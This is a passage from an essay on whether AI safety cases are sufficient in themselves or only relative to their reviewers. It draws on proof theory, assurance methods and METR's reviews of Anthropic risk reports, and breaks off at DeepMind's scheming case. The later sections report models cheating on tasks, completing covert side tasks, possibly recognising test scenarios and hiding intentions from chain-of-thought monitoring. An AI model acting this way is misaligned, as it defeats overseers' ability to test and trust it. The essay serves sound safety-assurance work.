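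Barrett and colleagues tried such calculations on a small part of a much larger AI safety case. This part argues that a developer could detect a new type of cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days. To be 95% sure of that conclusion, a reviewer would have to be about 99.3% sure of each of the seven components that need a probability. With the lower values they first made up for illustration, multiplying them gave 20%, and the cautious method of adding up all the doubts gave zero.

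These methods also penalise thoroughness. When a developer spells out an assumption, the calculated confidence drops because the argument now contains another uncertain claim, even though a reviewer should trust the argument more. Assurance 2.0 lets assessors adjust the result by hand to compensate, which brings back the judgment that the calculation was supposed to replace.

Other methods have done no better. Graydon and Holloway (2016), two NASA researchers, examined 12 of them in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. They changed some details in the examples each method's inventors had used, and found that all 12 methods could produce implausible results. They also found that the inventors seldom tested their methods by experiment or against past cases, and mostly relied on one example that came out well. Practitioners seem to share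 these doubts. Of the 19 interviewed for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, 13 viewed quantitative methods negatively and one viewed them positively.

Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend multiplying confidence or adding up doubts for general use. In their newer method, they consider why an argument has several claims. If testing and code analysis address the same concern, having both should raise confidence, but multiplying the two confidence values lowers it. They argue that this method avoids Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples. But they still treat confidence as a subjective judgment and use the numbers only to supplement the logical review.

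Even the starting numbers depend on the reviewer. Good's measure leaves out the prior, but Bloomfield and Rushby calculate confidence in a whole argument from posterior probabilities, which depend on the prior. In the earlier example, developer B's tests raised someone's confidence from 50% to 98%. The same tests would raise a more sceptical reviewer's confidence from 10% to only 85%.

Numbers are still useful, because verbal estimates can hide disagreement. Bloomfield and Rushby mention that American officials understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways before the Bay of Pigs invasion. If two reviewers write down 1% and 10% instead, they at least know what they disagree about.

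### Stakes and reviewers

British safety law requires an operator to keep risk below some limit and also to make it "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. This means adding safety measures until the money and trouble needed for the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

Under ALARP, a low risk may not be enough to make a safety case sufficient. Suppose M2 meets the legal limit, but a cheap filter would halve the remaining risk. The developer could leave the filter out under a fixed threshold but would have to add it under ALARP. If the filter only comes onto the market next year, a case that was sufficient this year could become insufficient even though M2 is no more dangerous.

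The required rigour also rises with the stakes. Clymer and colleagues want regulators to accept a much lower probability for the permanent loss of human control than for an accident that kills dozens of people. The aircraft software guidelines set different requirements for different levels of risk, as slides by Rushby (2017) show:

| Software level | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent check |
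|---|---|---|
| A (most critical) | 71 | 33 |
| B | 69 | 21 |
| C | 62 | 8 |
| D | 26 | 5 |

Moving from level C to level A adds 9 objectives and 25 independent checks, so the main extra requirement for the most dangerous software is that more people look at the evidence.

Rushby remarks in the slides that if a level A case is "compelling, comprehensible and valid", then cases at lower levels must be less so. He later answers that developers of less critical software can use weaker evidence, such as fewer tests, but can't simply drop claims, because that would leave a gap in the argument.

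Sufficiency can depend on the stakes without depending on the reviewers, so its dependence on stakes doesn't refute the absolute view. A bridge may be strong enough for cars and too weak for lorries, whichever engineer inspects it. A defender of the absolute view can treat safety cases the same way by including the use and the required level of safety in the top-level claim. ALARP is also compatible with the absolute view, although someone has to decide what counts as a grossly excessive cost, which a regulator can do once for everybody.

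The two reviewers of M2 show the other kind of dependence, because they reach different verdicts even though the model, the use and the legal limit are the same. High stakes make such disagreements more common, because they call for very low thresholds. A small chance of a flaw in the case hardly changes the total risk when the estimate is 10%, but it can be most of the risk when the estimate is one in a million.

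### Could better probabilities restore a common standard?

A defender of thresholds could reply that the reviewers disagree only because at least one of them is bad at estimating. Good estimators are calibrated, which means that of the arguments they give a 10% chance of being flawed, about 10% turn out to be flawed. Regulators could insist on calibrated reviewers.

Two calibrated reviewers can still disagree. Suppose 100 of 1,000 safety cases are flawed. One reviewer sees only the written cases, can't tell them apart, and gives each a 10% chance of being flawed. The other can also read the test logs, and she sorts the cases into two piles. The first pile has 900 cases, 9 of them flawed, and she gives each a 1% chance. The second has 100 cases, 91 of them flawed, and she gives each a 91% chance. Both reviewers are perfectly calibrated, but for any case in the first pile, one says 10% and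 the other says 1%, as the reviewers of M2 do.

The test logs would bring them into agreement. Barrett and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and suggest that the most realistic aim for AI may be for developers and regulators to share a detailed understanding of the risks and of how rigorously the developer has reduced them. Calibration is hard to check in any case, because a reviewer of AI safety cases may wait years to learn about a flaw, or never learn about it, whereas a weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained.

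A regulator could also require cautious assumptions, telling every reviewer to assume at least a 1% chance that the argument is flawed and at least a 1% risk of catastrophe if it is. Everyone would then get the same answer, but careful and careless developers would get the same allowance for error, and no case could show a risk below 1 in 10,000. If reviewers had to assume that a flawed argument makes catastrophe certain, no case could show a risk below 1%. Strigini and Povyakalo's worst-case method is less crude, but someone must still supply the probability that the software has no fault.

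A developer can get below such a floor by offering several independent arguments. Ord and colleagues praise a 2008 study of the Large Hadron Collider for doing this. The study argued that any black holes would decay immediately. If they didn't, they would keep their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have made dangerous ones. If they were stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to matter or have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Each argument covers the possibility that the previous one is wrong. If two fully independent arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. If the risk is 1% when both are flawed, this case adds one in a million to the total risk.

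This is an improvement, and the best practical advice to come out of the numerical approach, but reviewers have to judge whether the arguments really are independent. A developer might argue that M2 can't help with a weapon and also that a filter would block any such help. If the same people designed the tests and the filter, and none of them thought of a certain route to the weapon, both arguments could fail together.

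Reviewers could also agree to use one procedure. Barrett and colleagues had language models simulate a panel of experts estimating probabilities. Others can repeat the exercise, and early results suggest that language models predict some events as well as humans do. But any blind spot the models share will affect every reviewer who uses them.

The most solid basis for a common number is a track record. Rushby suggests supporting the 90% for aircraft software with the history of earlier software written to the same standard. Anyone can consult this history, so reviewers needn't rely on their own impressions, but they do have to decide what to count. Rushby thinks the record of level A software is still clean after the Boeing 737 Max crashes. As far as anyone knows, the flight-control software met its requirements, and the requirements were wrong. A reviewer who counts mistakes in the requirements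 as well as software faults will disagree with him. Developers of frontier AI have no comparable record, and Barrett and colleagues point out that they also have no engineering standard specifying how much assurance is enough.

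## The relative view: a case is sufficient for reviewers who can complete it

When two calibrated reviewers disagree because only one of them has read the test logs, neither has made a mistake. On the relative view, the safety case may be sufficient for the reviewer with the logs and insufficient for the other. More exactly, a written case is sufficient for a reviewer who meets two conditions:

1. With the knowledge, access and time they actually have, they can find true premises, warrants and evidence that close the gaps in the case.
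2. If nothing true would close a gap, they would notice and refuse the case.

The second condition excludes reviewers who complete the case correctly only by luck. A reviewer who always assumes that the developer did the necessary checks will complete the case correctly when the developer did them, but will make the same assumption when the developer didn't.

This standard is relative to what reviewers can do, not to their opinions. A recipe that begins "make a roux" is enough for a trained cook but not for a beginner, even if the beginner feels confident.

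### Three reviewers of M2

The written case for M2 contains only the result that M failed 20 tasks. The three missing premises are that (1) the tasks would catch any dangerous model that tried its best, (2) M tried its best, and (3) M2 can't cause H unless M can. Suppose all three are true. The developer made M2 by training M a little further to be polite, which taught it nothing dangerous.

Anna, an engineer at the company, helped biologists choose the tasks. She also trained M on similar tasks to draw out any hidden ability, and it still failed. She has gone through the record of every change between M and M2. She can supply all three premises and accepts the case.

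Ben works for the regulator. He knows as much about biology and AI testing as Anna does, but he has only the written case. He sees which premises are missing but can't find out whether they are true, so he refuses to accept the case.

Carla reviews safety cases for a consulting firm. She thinks M2 is just M under a new name, which would make premise (3) trivially true, and she takes the quality of the tests for granted. She accepts the case too. Her conclusion is true, but she reached it through a false premise, much as Alice read the right time from a stopped clock.

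Suppose the developer connects M2 to a search tool that enables it to cause H, but doesn't change the safety case. Premise (3) is then false.

| Reviewer | How they connect M to M2 | Verdict before the tool | Verdict after the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Has read the record of changes | Accepts | Refuses |
| Ben | Can't | Refuses | Refuses |
| Carla | Believes they are the same model | Accepts | Accepts |

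Acceptance alone is useless as a standard. Anna and Carla both accepted the case before the developer added the tool, and Carla still accepted it afterwards, when the model was dangerous. On the relative view, the case was sufficient for Anna until the tool was added, was never sufficient for Ben or Carla, and is now sufficient for nobody.

Ben refused both the harmless model and the dangerous one, so his refusal is poor evidence about M2, but it does show what he lacks to complete the case. A longer document or a login to the developer's records might help him. On the relative view, either could make the case sufficient for him.

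### Unstated premises

An enthymeme is an argument with an unstated premise. For example, "Elvis is a man, so Elvis is mortal" leaves out the premise that all men are mortal. In *Don't worry, be gappy! On the unproblematic gappiness of alleged fallacies*, Paglieri (2016) argues that such gaps are typically harmless, and that even the arguments textbooks condemn as fallacies are often no worse than ordinary enthymemes.

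Philosophers disagree about what the missing premise does. Textbooks treat it as a filler that makes the argument formally valid. Grennan (1994), the source of the Elvis example, replies in *Are "Gap-Fillers" Missing Premisses?* that the speaker has already implied "if Elvis is a man, he is mortal", and that the general premise is a reason to believe this. His account fits safety cases well. A developer who writes that M failed the tests and that M2 is therefore safe has already claimed that M's failure is enough to show M2 is safe, and the reviewer needs a reason to believe that claim.

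Stephen Toulmin's model of argument, from the 1950s, includes such reasons. According to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025), all notations for safety arguments build on this model. In Toulmin's terms, M's failures are the data for the claim that M2 is harmless. The warrant needs backing, such as a record of dangerous models that passed similar tests. A rebuttal states an exception ("unless M held back"), and a qualifier such as "very probably" gives the strength of the claim.

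Toulmin also held that the backing for warrants differs from field to field. A lawyer may cite a statute where a biologist would cite an experiment. An outsider may therefore see a gap where an insider sees an ordinary step. This only partly supports the relative view, because everyone in a profession can share its warrants, and sufficiency would then be relative to the field but not to individual reviewers. AI testing is too young to have many settled warrants, though, so two specialists may well disagree about what a failed test proves.

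Spelling out every warrant can also make a case harder to follow. Hawkins observes that many safety cases mix the argument about risk with the reasons for trusting that argument, and grow so large and rambling that readers can't find the main point. He would move those reasons into separate "confidence arguments" and write them only for the parts that need them. If he is right, adding true and relevant material can make a case less sufficient for its actual readers.

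### Gaps in mathematical proofs

Mathematics has the strictest standard for a complete argument, a formal derivation in which every step follows from stated axioms by a fixed rule. But DeDeo and Duede (2026) point out in *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* that proofs in the best journals are full of gaps and tacit assumptions and still establish their theorems. One proof they discuss has 17 theorems, lemmas and similar statements, while its formal version has at least 910 statements and definitions.

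Mathematicians adapt the level of detail in their writing to their readers. *Mathematicians writing for mathematicians* (2019) follows a PhD student and his supervisor who spent two years revising the student's very detailed first draft, largely to suit its intended audience. A defender of the relative view can argue that, under the absolute view, engineers would have to meet a stricter standard than mathematicians set for each other. The comparison is plausible because Aberdein and Ashton (2023), in *Argumentation in Mathematical Practice*, find that important parts of mathematical reasoning closely resemble reasoning outside mathematics.

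In *Intentional gaps in mathematical proofs* (2003), the philosopher Don Fallis distinguished three kinds of gap. Hamami quotes his definitions in *Mathematical Rigor, Proof Gap and the Validity of Mathematical Inference* (2014). Each kind has an equivalent in the case for M2.

| Kind of gap | In a proof | In the case for M2 |
|---|---|---|
| Enthymematic | The author has the steps in mind but doesn't state them | The developer correctly found that the changes to M were harmless, and left this out |
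| Untraversed | The author hasn't tried to check every step | The developer never compared M2 with M |
| Inferential | The steps the author has in mind don't prove the theorem | The developer compared them and wrongly concluded that the changes were harmless |

The written case is identical in all three situations, so a reviewer can't tell from the text which one applies. A reviewer who trusts the developer to have made a sound comparison will be right if the gap is enthymematic and wrong in the other two situations.

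The philosopher Jody Azzouni argues that mathematicians can rely on proofs with missing steps because an ordinary proof indicates a formal derivation that a machine could check. If he is right, mathematics supports the absolute view at least as much as the relative one. The proof would be good because a complete argument exists, and the reader's training would only help them see that argument.

In *A problem with the dependence of informal proofs on formal proofs*, Tanswell (2015) objects that each informal proof has too many different formal counterparts for them to explain what makes it correct. In *Why the naïve Derivation Recipe model cannot explain how mathematicians' proofs secure mathematical knowledge*, Larvor (2016) sees a regress in the idea that a proof is a recipe for a derivation. Such a proof has to show that a suitable derivation exists, but that is a further mathematical conclusion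 that must itself be established. In *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) even deny that a proof must be formalizable to have epistemic value.

Tanswell's point also applies to safety cases. One reviewer might support premise (3) with the record of changes, and another by running new tests on both models. Both completions could be correct, so there is no single complete case that the short one abbreviates. The relative view allows this because it requires only that each reviewer can find some correct completion.

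Standards of proof have also changed. Euclid read some facts off his diagrams, and for two thousand years thoughtful people took his geometry as the model of rigour. Mathematicians now regard those steps as gaps. Hamami concludes that formal derivation is too rigid a standard to explain this change, because it is the same in every period. A defender of the absolute view can fairly answer that the gaps were always there and nobody saw them, but that should make anyone cautious about declaring a safety case free of gaps today.

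Trained readers also repair mistakes, sometimes without noticing. DeDeo and Duede give a faulty proof that there is no largest prime number. Suppose that N is the largest, multiply all the numbers up to N together, and add one. No number from 2 to N divides the result, so the result must be a larger prime. The last step is wrong, because when N is 5 the result is 121, which is 11 × 11. But the result always has a prime factor larger than N, which is enough to prove the theorem. An expert may correct the step in her head, while a beginner may simply believe it. Both end up with a true theorem, as Anna and Carla both ended up with a true claim about M2.

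The comparison with mathematics fails because a reviewer of safety cases needs facts that she can't derive or look up. A mathematician can complete a proof by reasoning from published axioms and definitions, but a reviewer can't tell whether a developer's scoring script was broken, or what the developer did to M2 after the tests, without information from the developer. Training therefore helps the reviewer much less, and she mostly needs to see the developer's records. Mistakes in an important proof can also be corrected later, since other people often find them when they try to use it, whereas a developer that has released a dangerous model may not be able to take it back.

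### Enough evidence and a legible case

Even a reviewer with full access may be unable to pass on what she knows. A developer might have enough evidence to convince a relevant expert who studied all of it for a long time, and still not have a legible safety case. A legible case is one that other people can audit, with thorough arguments and no important errors. Some AI safety researchers expect it to be substantially harder to produce than the evidence that would convince the expert.

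Anna's confidence rests partly on having watched M fail and on knowing which of her colleagues check their scripts twice. An auditor can't gain a year of such experience in two weeks, and Anna would struggle to write hers down.

The relative view can easily describe this situation: the case is sufficient for Anna and insufficient for the auditor. On the absolute view, it is just insufficient. Yet a company in this position may be right to believe that its model is safe. If the regulator lets the company go ahead, the public has to take Anna's word. If the regulator refuses, it will sometimes block a harmless model, as Ben did.

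Any developer can predict that an expert who studied the evidence would be convinced. But until someone has spent the months needed to study the evidence, the developer doesn't know whether its case is sufficient for anyone.

### Persuasion, lenient reviewers and harmless gaps

Under the relative view, persuading Carla does not make the case sufficient for her, because she completed it with a falsehood. Critics may still object that "sufficient for Carla" only means "persuasive to Carla", and in practice this objection is harder to answer. Ben's superiors can see that Anna and Carla both approved the case, but not what either of them assumed. To tell the two approvals apart, they would have to ask for reasons in writing, which amounts to asking for a more complete case. Once Anna has written her reasons down, most of the gaps are gone, and Ben's superiors can judge the longer document instead.

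Developers might also shop for lenient reviewers. Choosing Carla wouldn't help them, because under the definition the case isn't sufficient for her, but they could choose Anna, who works for the company. A case could be sufficient for a dozen employees and nobody else, and nothing in the relative view makes Ben's verdict more important than theirs.

An author can also dismiss hostile reviewers as unqualified. In 2012 the mathematician Shinichi Mochizuki claimed to have proved the abc conjecture, in more than 500 pages that nearly all mathematicians found impossible to follow. Quanta Magazine's *Why Mathematical Proof Is a Social Compact* (2023) recounts that two mathematicians later found what one called a "serious, unfixable gap", and that Mochizuki said they had failed to understand his work. An AI developer could say the same to any critic. On the relative view the developer might be right,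 since a case can be sufficient for some reviewers and not for others. A rule based on this view therefore has to specify who the reviewers are or what qualifications and access they need, which the view itself doesn't determine.

A defender of the absolute view can also reply that a gap any expert can fill doesn't count as a gap. For example, a developer needn't explain that failing 20 out of 20 tasks means failing every task. This seems right for enthymematic gaps in Hamami's sense, which readers can easily close from common background knowledge, and it lets the absolute view accept most published proofs. But it doesn't help with M2, where premises (2) and (3) depend on what one company did to its models, and premise (1) depends on how the company chose the tasks. Even well-trained experts can't supply these facts from general knowledge.

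The reply raises the question of how much a reviewer may add. With enough time and access, Anna could complete a document containing only the sentence "M2 is safe" by carrying out the whole assessment herself. Hamami describes the same problem with proofs. Researchers have used a proof assistant to derive the prime number theorem, which describes how primes become rarer as numbers get larger, from basic axioms. If a step is free of gaps whenever a derivation exists, then a one-step "proof" from the axioms to the theorem is free of gaps, but no mathematician would accept it.

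So the relative view needs a limit on completion. Fallis's definition of an enthymematic gap suggests that the developer must already have the missing material, so that the reviewer only has to recover it. If Anna has to run tests that nobody has run, she is helping to write the safety case rather than reviewing it. This limit would exclude the empty document in most cases, but not when the developer has a full argument in its files and hasn't written it up. In that case, the document is excluded only if the reviewer doesn't have enough time to complete it.

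### An ideal reviewer

Many of these difficulties arise because real reviewers are ignorant, busy or biased. An ideal reviewer could replace them, such as the universal audience described by the philosopher Chaïm Perelman. In *Rigor in Context*, published in CMS Notes, Zoe Ashton defines this as an imagined audience that represents all reasonable people, and argues that mathematicians aim their proofs at it. A safety case would then be sufficient if it satisfied this audience, whoever actually reviewed it.

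Whether this is the absolute view again depends on what the imagined people know. If they have only common knowledge and good sense, they can't complete the case for M2, and the standard is close to stand-alone sufficiency, except that the case may omit obvious steps. If they can also see everything the developer has done, they could complete a nearly empty document, so what the developer wrote hardly matters.

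A useful standard has to lie between these extremes. One option is to ask whether the case would be sufficient for an imagined specialist in AI testing who has the test logs and three weeks to read them. A defender of Assurance 2.0 who lets an imagined competent reviewer decide which doubts are credible reaches nearly the same position. Once everyone has agreed on the imagined specialist, the verdict no longer varies with the real reviewer. But people still have to choose the specialist's knowledge, access and time, and two regulators could choose differently.

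They also have to predict what the specialist would think. Anna may imagine reasonable people who know how careful her team is, while Ben may imagine reasonable people who have seen companies exaggerate.

### Whether reviewers find the same faults

The choice between the two views would matter much less in practice if competent reviewers of the same safety case nearly always found the same faults. The little evidence available suggests that they often don't.

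Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006), in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, had two of their team separately look for faulty reasoning in three real safety cases. Two came from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation. One supported a plan to let aircraft fly closer together vertically, and the other was a preliminary argument for the safety of European airspace as a whole. The third concerned a store for radioactive waste in the Opalinus Clay, a rock formation in Switzerland.

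| Safety case | Faults found by A | Faults found by B | Found by both | Separate faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical separation | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Whole airspace | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |
| Opalinus Clay | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2, after they dropped one |

The figures for vertical separation depend on how we count a repeated fault. Fifteen of the 29 faults were repetitions of the same bad inference. B marked it every time, while A marked it four times and then stopped. If A had marked every instance, the two would have agreed on 15 of the 29 faults. If the repeated inference counts only once, they found 15 separate faults and agreed on one. Each also marked two passages as ambiguous or misleading, but not the same two.

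They did agree that the whole-airspace case had an important flaw. Its conclusion that the whole airspace was safe was based on the safety of each region, and it left out what happens when one controller hands an aircraft over to the next.

On the absolute view, the faults are in the argument and each reviewer missed some of them. We can then roughly estimate how many both missed from the overlap in what they found. In the whole-airspace case, B found 4 of A's 10 faults, or 40%. If B found 40% of all the faults, B's 8 imply a total of 20, and both reviewers missed 6 of those. This assumes that every fault was equally easy for B to find, which is doubtful, since A marked four irrelevant premises and two omissions of key evidence and B marked no faults of either kind.

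On the relative view, some of these faults may be gaps that a better-informed reader could close. The team chose cases that non-experts could analyse, so neither reviewer needed expert knowledge of air traffic or nuclear waste. The vertical-separation case gives four premises for its claim that the design of flight crew training is valid. Three state only that somebody has specified parts of the training, which Greenwell and colleagues say doesn't help in judging whether the design is valid. A training specialist might know why such a specification is good evidence, or might agree that it isn't.

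The study is small. It aimed to collect fallacies, and used two reviewers to find more of them. It did not assess whether the systems were safe. Still, the reviewers agreed on a common list after comparing notes, and both found Opalinus Clay the most compelling of the three. They seem to have missed different faults more often than they disagreed about whether something was a fault. This fits the absolute view fairly well, and is a good reason to use more than one reviewer whichever view is right.

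*Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* reports that referees sometimes disagree even about whether an argument is a proof, and in particular about whether its gaps are substantial. The paper draws on 95 interviews with journal editors and more than 100 referee reports and other letters. Interviews can show that such disagreements happen, but not how often. Mathematicians accept that peer review doesn't guarantee correctness, but value it for adding "a bit of certainty".

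Verdicts on the same text can also change. In the nineteenth century, Camille Jordan gave a proof that a closed curve divides the plane into an inside and an outside. Mathematicians long thought the proof was beyond repair, but many now think its flaws are modest and easy to fix. If experts can be wrong for decades about whether they could complete a proof, a reviewer can be wrong about whether a safety case is sufficient even for herself.

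## What happened when outsiders reviewed AI safety arguments

In May 2026, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Californian nonprofit that tests AI models and reviews developers' claims about them, published its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR agreed with Anthropic that the model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk from automated R&D, but found that Anthropic's own report hadn't shown this. In a risk report, such as this one from February 2026, a developer argues how large the catastrophic risk from its models is. Anthropic's report is close in form to a safety case.

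The section under review dealt with AI systems that do research and development (R&D) by themselves. Such systems might speed up AI progress dramatically, or help to develop weapons. Anthropic's argument had four steps:

1. Opus 4.6 can't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.
2. So it is not able, or nearly able, to fully automate AI research.
3. AI research is the field Anthropic knows best, and it gives early warning of what models can do in other fields.
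4. So the risk that Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, causes a catastrophe by automating R&D in any field is very low.

METR thought step 3 was probably right, but Anthropic had given no argument for it. Someone who knew how well AI models do in biology and cybersecurity might be able to supply the missing warrant, but the reviewers said they lacked that expertise.

The move from step 2 to step 4 has a different problem. It relies on the unstated premise that only full automation is dangerous, which the reviewers rejected. Even without full automation, AI progress could speed up enormously if AI systems did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction of research. If the reviewers are right, stating the premise wouldn't close the gap, because the premise is false. Anthropic would have to change the argument, for example by showing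 that Opus 4.6 couldn't do most of the work either.

### A survey of 16 employees

The main evidence for step 1 was a survey. Opus 4.6 scored too well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests for them to measure its limits, so Anthropic asked 16 employees whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and scaffolding (the software that helps a model carry out long tasks).

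The most reassuring answer they could choose was that this was unlikely, with a chance under 50%. Someone who put the chance at 45% would choose the same answer as someone who put it at 0.1%, so even if all 16 chose it, their average estimate could be anywhere from zero to almost 50%. METR suggested adding an answer for chances below 1% or letting people write in a percentage.

Five of the 16 participants at first chose a different answer. Three thought such a replacement likely and two thought it already possible, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, from March 2026. Anthropic contacted these five again and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But Anthropic privately told the reviewers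 that one of the five had never directly answered the question. In its original May review, METR called this a significant issue because Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no.

Anthropic followed up only with the people whose answers suggested a higher risk. If any of the other 11 had misread the question and made the model look too weak, the mistake stayed in the results. The employees could also see from the survey's title and opening line that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a higher danger level. The heading above the key question mentioned capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought all this might have nudged people towards reassuring answers. METR also doubted, based on its own experiments with programmers, that people can judge how much AI affects their work.

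The reviewers therefore relied on other evidence, including results from their own tests of Opus 4.6. By May the public had also been using the model for months, and nobody had credibly reported that it had substantially automated a dangerous field of science. Anthropic privately shared further results, including examples of the model's mistakes, which helped but weren't enough. With only the evidence in the original report, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion.

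By May, months of public use had provided good evidence about Opus 4.6, but that evidence existed only because Anthropic had released the model. Someone deciding in February whether to release it couldn't have used that evidence to fill the gap in the safety case. A later reviewer may therefore be able to complete a case that was insufficient for everyone when the decision was made.

### Three ratings for each claim

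METR rates the main claims in a report in three ways:

- **Adequacy of information:** whether the developer explains its evidence clearly, or leaves ambiguities that it could easily resolve by sharing more.
- **Analytical rigor:** whether the reasoning supports the claim, and whether the developer is realistic about how strong the evidence is.
- **Agreement with the claim:** whether the reviewers believe that evidence "in this report or from other sources" strongly supports it.

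These are the ratings for the core of Anthropic's argument, in the version of the review that takes account of corrections Anthropic planned to make:

| Claim | Analytical rigor | Adequacy of information | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 can't, and can't nearly, fully automate R&D in key fields | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not applicable | Uncertain |
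| The risk of a catastrophe from automated R&D is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |

The reviewers accepted the premise and the conclusion but were unsure about the step between them. A single verdict of "sufficient" or "insufficient" would not have shown this.

The ratings mostly separate whether the written case supports its claim from whether these particular reviewers are justified in accepting it. The exception is the rating for the worst faults, because METR calls an issue critical only if it is severe enough to make the reviewers significantly disagree with the report's key conclusion. METR found no critical issues in May, but says that without outside evidence it would have asked for much more information, and would have rated some issues as critical if Anthropic hadn't then supplied enough.

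A reviewer who knew less could have given the same flaw in the same text a worse rating. A defender of the absolute view can reply that the flaw would be the same, and that the rating measures how much it affected the reviewers' opinion. This is right, but it means that "no critical issues" describes the effect on those reviewers, not the quality of the written argument. A regulator who read only that phrase might think Anthropic's argument had nearly passed.

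The May result fits easily with the absolute view, on which the case was insufficient even though its top-level claim was probably true. METR's wording also fits this view, since it calls the evidence in the report "inadequate" while accepting the claim it was supposed to prove.

The relative view has more trouble with this review. The reviewers could justify the claim, but largely by replacing Anthropic's argument. If nobody has seen the model automate any dangerous field after months of public use, that supports the conclusion directly, without the survey or the idea that AI research gives early warning. To avoid counting nearly empty documents as sufficient, the relative view must limit reviewers to recovering material the developer already has. Under that limit, the report was insufficient for these reviewers too, because Anthropic couldn't have had evidence from months of public use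 in February.

### What private answers changed

The March 2026 review is better evidence for the relative view, because it shows the same reviewers changing their minds about the same text. It concerned a separate report on sabotage, in which Anthropic argued that the risk of Opus 4.6 acting on its own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. METR read an unredacted copy and asked Anthropic to clarify more than two dozen points. When an answer removed an objection but didn't appear in the report, the reviewers marked the issue as resolved by private correspondence.

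One of these issues concerned a test of whether a model can misbehave so rarely that nobody sees it during testing, but often enough that it happens at least once after release. Anthropic's draft of 11 February said that the testers hadn't drawn out the model's full ability, without giving the model's score. When the reviewers asked, Anthropic told them the score was low, but other readers of the draft couldn't find this out. Anthropic then added information to the version of 3 March, and METR dropped the issue completely.

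Another objection concerned Anthropic's scan of its training environments for rewards that might encourage the model to seek power. The reviewers downgraded this issue from significant to minor after Anthropic privately gave them more details of the results, including that the scan had failed for 4% of the environments and that people had done a basic check of those.

More information didn't always reassure the reviewers. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at secretly completing suspicious side tasks. It then told the reviewers that these experiments had flaws in their method and the model's real performance was probably lower. METR became slightly less worried about this ability, but also slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments. Someone who had read only the report would have had no reason to change their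 mind on either point.

The relative view predicts all this, because the text stayed the same while the reviewers' knowledge and verdicts changed. The absolute view can also explain it, because the February draft left out the test score whether or not anyone knew the score, and Anthropic repaired the draft by adding to the text.

Some gaps remained even for well-informed reviewers. One of Anthropic's four main claims was that Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests. METR was uncertain about this because it suspected that the model could recognise artificial test scenarios and behave better in them. It had also seen bad behaviour that Anthropic's assessment missed, which suggested there might be more. In its own measurements, METR caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs, compared with five for its predecessor, although it hadn't checked the two models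 in exactly the same way.

The reviewers still agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion. As in May, they said they were more confident because the public had already been using the model, in this case for some weeks, without major incidents.

### The pilot review

The pilot, seven months before the May review, went better for Anthropic. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) found the evidence for the most important parts rigorous enough, in total, to support the conclusion that Claude Opus 4 posed a very low risk of catastrophic sabotage. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. After both sides revised their documents, there were 9 minor and 3 significant issues. Some of these were new, and Anthropic had dealt with others in conversation or separate written answers, so the difference doesn't equal the number of faults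 it fixed in the text.

| Review | Change in issues between versions | Did the written evidence support the conclusion? | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, Opus 4 and 4.1 | Minor from 17 to 9, significant from 6 to 3 | Yes, on the whole | Experience with earlier models |
| March 2026, sabotage by Opus 4.6 | 6 minor and 2 significant removed | Partly, with several weak subclaims | Weeks of public use, own tests |
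| May 2026, automated R&D by Opus 4.6 | 1 minor and 1 significant removed | No | Months of public use, own tests |

In all three reviews, METR agreed that the risk was low or very low. The table doesn't show that Anthropic's arguments got worse, since the reports covered different risks and the models became more capable. It is easier to argue that a model can't do harm when the model is weak.

The pilot included a real example of the step from M to M2. Anthropic argued that its conclusion about Opus 4 also held for its successor, Opus 4.1, but some details of how the models differed were confidential. The reviewers agreed, and said they had relied on information redacted from the public version. That version described some of the differences, but its readers had to trust the reviewers about the rest.

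The pilot also showed that insiders can be wrong about their own system. Models like Opus 4 write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this chain of thought for signs of bad intentions. But if training punishes a model for what it writes there, the model may learn to leave out its bad intentions while still acting on them. METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions it wanted to make, including several about the chain of thought. Anthropic first replied that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When the reviewers asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

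A reviewer who trusted Anthropic's first answer would have completed the case with a premise that might well be false. Someone with full access to Anthropic's staff could have made the same mistake, because the staff who answered were mistaken too. It helped to ask for the evidence behind the answer. The relative view requires that a reviewer be able to notice when no true premise would fill a gap in the case. This example supports that requirement and shows how hard it is to meet.

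The reviewers wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen Anthropic's answers to the checklist, to find out whether the accounts matched. By the time they published, they had interviewed only one, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. They also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, it had used to train one model than another. A developer that wanted to deceive the reviewers would have had many opportunities.

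### DeepMind's scheming case

A much more distant group of outsiders reviewed a safety case from Google DeepMind. In 2025 DeepMind published an argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers didn't intend. The argument has two premises:

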